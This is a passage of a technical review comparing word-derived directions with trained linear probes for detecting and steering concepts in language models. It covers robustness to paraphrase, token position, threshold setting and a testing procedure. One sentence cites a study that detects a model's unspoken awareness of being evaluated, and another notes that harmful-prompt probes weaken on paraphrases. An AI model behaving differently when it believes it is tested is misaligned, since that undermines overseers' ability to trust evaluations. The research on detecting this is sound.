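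Language models have made it easier to produce such labels, though it still takes some work. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built datasets for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took sentences from old books as templates and had a language model write two versions of each, one with the concept and one without. They used a second prompt to label the results, revising it until it agreed with at least 360 hand-made labels more than 90% of the time. They kept only pairs whose two versions got opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept. Anyone can use these examples to train a probe on another model.

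Probes for ambition on the later layers of Llama-3-8B were right 91% to 92% of the time. But a probe on the average of the input embeddings, before any layer had run, reached 87%. Most of the score could therefore come from vocabulary, such as "aim" and "million followers" in one of the positive examples. When Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. This control doesn't rule out reliance on vocabulary, because shuffling also destroys the link between words and labels.

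Longer texts gave better evidence that the layers contribute something. In 32-sentence stories where only two sentences expressed ambition, the score from the probe on the current hidden state rose at those sentences and fell afterwards. The score from the probe on the running average of all hidden states did not show this pattern.

### Word directions and learned directions on the same task

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) make the closest thing to a direct comparison in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. The direction learned from examples was the difference between the mean hidden states for the two groups. The word direction was the average unembedding vector for five cautious ways to begin a reply, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average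 for five confident ones, such as "The". They report that both directions separated the groups with an AUC of about 1, although the cosine between the directions was only 0.11.

A direction taken from words matched a learned one, but the test was easy. The length of the entity's input embedding alone distinguished invented entities from real ones with 83% accuracy. The AUC given for the difference of means may instead be that of a logistic probe that Galeone and colleagues trained on the same hidden states. The words are also typical openings of the model's replies, not names for the concept, and some were chosen by looking at what the model wrote when it made things up. The result is therefore little evidence about whether the word "fictional" would have worked.

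Galeone and colleagues added each direction to the hidden states. The word-based direction reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40% of the questions about invented entities, without causing refusals on questions about real ones. The difference of means led to more made-up answers.

They also built a direction for refusal from words such as "No" and "cannot". Its cosine with the word-based detection direction was 0.12, which they interpret as a weak but real alignment, since unrelated directions would give about 0.02. The word lists offer a simpler explanation. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while "It" has a positive sign in one and a negative sign in the other. If all the words had orthogonal vectors of equal length, these shared words alone would produce a cosine of

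$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{20} + \tfrac{1}{20} - \tfrac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{0.4}\,\sqrt{0.5}} \approx 0.11 .$$

This would also help explain why the value hardly changed between the base model and its instruction-tuned version.

Other comparisons are less direct. In the swaps on Claude, a word's J-lens direction did about as well (60%) as the J-space component of an average over labelled prompts (61%). In *Bag of Dims*, a trained probe scored only 0.018 AUC higher than counting signs, but counting signs already used labelled anchor words.

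The choice of words can matter a lot when no single word names the concept. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used J-lens readings to predict whether a model would emit a marker associated with being tested. The original word list had a median AUC of 0.531 over four benchmarks, barely above chance, and an extended list had 0.717. The extended list's AUC on individual benchmarks ranged from near chance to 0.821. A poor result with one word list therefore doesn't show that a probe is necessary.

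### Detecting a concept and changing the output

A probe can use anything correlated with its labels, even if the rest of the model doesn't respond to it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced which parts of a model contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's output. Removing the parts that contributed only to the probe's score never changed the output in three of four settings, and changed it in 25% of cases in the fourth. Removing the parts that contributed only to the output always changed the output but had little effect on the probe's score.

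Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, examined this difference for 50 concepts and four models. For each concept, they had a language model write completions that express the concept and neutral ones that don't. The tokens that occur only in the first group form the concept's token set, and its expression is the total probability $q$ that the model gives to these tokens. Let $r$ be the list that has a 1 for each token in the set and a 0 for every other token. The direction that raises $q$ fastest from a given hidden state is

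$$g = J^{\top}\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}\big)\, r ,$$

where $p$ holds the next-token probabilities and $J$ is the Jacobian from this hidden state to the logits. This is close to a J-lens direction for a group of words, but it applies to one context instead of an average over many, and it includes the softmax.

Adding a small vector $v$ to the hidden state changes the expression by $g \cdot v$. Shafran and Geva split this change into three factors:

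$$g \cdot v = \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\operatorname{Corr}_p(r, Jv) .$$

The standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how strongly the output responds to $v$. The second, responsiveness, equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 when the concept's tokens have half the probability and 0.01 when they have 0.01% of it, so a concept that barely fits the context is hard to promote. The third, alignment, measures whether $v$ raises the right tokens.

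In ordinary web text, low capacity reduced the effect of a difference-of-means direction by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, adding the direction could suppress the concept it represents. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last position had over three times the capacity of earlier positions. But adding the "green" direction at the word "green" affected the answer 3.2 times as much as adding it at the last position, because alignment was 0.88 at "green" and 0.14 at the last position.

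The most effective direction for a concept also changed from one context to another. In most of the models, the directions from two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction found in one context kept at most 40% of its alignment in another. This is a problem for steering with any fixed direction, whether it comes from a word or from labels. Shafran and Geva did not score the token-set direction as a detector, so these results don't show that fixed directions work badly for reading concepts.

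The paper's "causal probes" show how much detection depends on directions that barely affect the output. They are linear probes confined to the 128 directions with the greatest capacity. This restriction lowered median detection accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and it improved steering by between 17% (Llama) and 118% (Gemma). An output-based word direction might likewise trail a trained probe by a few points because the probe also uses information that barely affects the output.

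### Where in the text to read

A text can be about a concept without every token showing it. In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) compared scores for tokens inside and outside passages that people had labelled with a concept. Even at the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens inside scored higher than 98% of those outside. Only a small group of very high scores reliably indicated the concept.

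They give a partial explanation using a simplified model of an attention head that selects tokens by how strongly each expresses a concept and then writes along the same direction. In this model, each layer multiplies the gap between two tokens' scores by $1 + \lambda\gamma V$, where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ measure the strength of the head and $V$ is the attention-weighted variance of the scores. High scores move further from the rest until attention concentrates on the tokens with extreme scores. The theory doesn't explain how some tokens come to score higher in the first place.

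For detection, this suggests taking the highest score in the text. The table shows F1 scores for trained linear directions in an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that handles text and images. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found).

| Dataset | Last token | Best other method | Highest-scoring token |
|---|---|---|---|
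| COCO (images) | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces (images) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Pascal (images) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE (text) | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (text) | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

(The other methods include averaging over tokens and asking the model directly.)

Detection usually worked best when only the top 5% to 10% of tokens in labelled passages exceeded the threshold, although the performance of sparse-autoencoder features hardly depended on this share. Goldberg and colleagues chose the thresholds on labelled validation data and did not test word directions. A J-lens user could try the same rule, but scoring a text by its highest-scoring token makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. If each unrelated token independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance that at least one token in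 an unrelated 500-token text exceeds it is $1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$.

The token position also matters when learning a direction. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, learned directions for 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B from the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. They changed only which token they used, keeping the training prompts and learning method the same.

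| Concepts | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 12.1% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 13.5% | 54.7% | 33.9% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 78.8% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Average over all five classes | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% |

The percentages are the shares of concepts for which steering succeeded. Fears seem almost impossible to steer from three of the four adjacent tokens and fairly easy to steer from the fourth. Choosing the token at each layer by its attention to the instruction that introduced the concept raised the average to 78.2%. Detection might depend less on token position than steering does, but a position clearly still has to be chosen even with labels.

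### Learned directions and reworded prompts

A direction learned from examples can depend on the wording of those examples. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained probes to distinguish a model fine-tuned on correct answers from one fine-tuned on wrong ones. The AUC was almost exactly 1 in most of the models, but it fell to near chance on paraphrased versions of the same questions. This case is extreme, and it is unusual because the probe compares two versions of a model rather than two kinds of text.

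Probes for harmful prompts also become less accurate on new data. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), classifiers on the hidden states of a Gemma model were 99% accurate on familiar data. On paraphrased data, accuracy was 82.7% for a support vector machine and 90.2% for a small neural network. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes clearly beat word matching on prompts designed to defeat keywords. Much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set, where the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

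Probes sometimes fail because of the model's representation rather than the probe itself. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order, negation or translation, then trained new probes on each altered set. On simple statements, the probes' AUC started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the wording became less predictable to the model. The probes were trained on the altered wording, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the drop. AUC also fell on questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. More labels would not fully solve this problem, which would also affect a word direction.

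Other results are more encouraging. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes for correct answers kept an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions, a loss of 7.2%. The rewording only added phrases such as "Simply put", so this was a mild test. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) describes a transformation learned from how hidden states change when the prompt changes. The transformation mostly carried over to paraphrases of that prompt, except in the earliest layers. In one model, it carried over mainly in the deeper layers. These findings favour testing later layers when the wording varies, but they don't identify a layer that is reliable for every concept.

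### Thresholds for rare concepts

A high AUC doesn't guarantee that most alarms will be correct, because that also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose 1% of texts contain it, and a reading detects 90% of those and gives a false alarm on 5% of the others. Among 10,000 texts, 100 contain the concept and the reading finds 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 others. The precision is

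$$\frac{90}{90 + 495} \approx 15\% ,$$

so about five out of six alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% without any loss of detection.

One can set such a threshold without examples of the concept by collecting texts known not to contain it and choosing a value that only, say, 1% of their scores exceed. This takes many texts, because even if none of 300 independent texts without the concept exceeds the threshold, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval). Unlabelled texts are a risky substitute, because if 1% of them contain the concept and those score highest, a threshold at the 99th percentile would fall among the cases it is supposed to detect.

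The negatives also have to resemble the texts the reading will be used on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* warns that a threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another. For France, the negatives should include texts about Italy and French restaurants in other countries, at the lengths expected in use. A threshold based on recipes and computer code would be too low for travel writing.

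### A procedure for testing a word direction

These results suggest a way to test whether the vector for "France" reads the concept of France in a particular model.

1. **Write the word list and divide the prompts.** Fix the names of the concept in advance. Collect implicit prompts that share no distinctive vocabulary with those names, and write several paraphrases of each. Keep all prompts based on the same fact together, so that the Eiffel Tower doesn't appear in both the development set and the final test.
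2. **Choose the layer and position on the development set.** *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures, for each layer, the share of prompts on which the logit lens ranks the correct answer first. The same measure works with the implied concept in place of the answer. Compare the last token with the highest-scoring token, and then keep both choices fixed.
3. **Compare the word with alternatives.** Read the same hidden states along random directions, along words as common as "France", and along related words such as "Italy" and "Paris". If "Italy" scores as high as "France" on prompts about France, the direction may represent European countries in general. The earlier check with averaged input embeddings belongs here too.
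4. **Train a probe on the development set.** Choosing the layer and position already used those labels, so the fair competitor is a probe with access to the same ones. Training it on 10, 50 and 200 examples would show how many labels the word direction is worth. If the probe does much better on the final test, the hidden states contain information about France that the word direction misses.
5. **Set the threshold on separate negatives.** Then report detection and false alarms on the final test, for each paraphrase as well as on average, and calculate the precision for the expected frequency of the concept.
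6. **Intervene.** Swap "France" for "Italy" in questions about the capital, the currency before the euro and the language, and check whether each answer changes to match. Repeat the change with random directions of the same length. Galeone and colleagues used 100 random directions and 10 pairs of irrelevant words as controls, and none of them affected the output format that their word direction changed every time.

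A direction that passes the first five steps but fails the last could still serve as a detector if its false-alarm rate is low enough.
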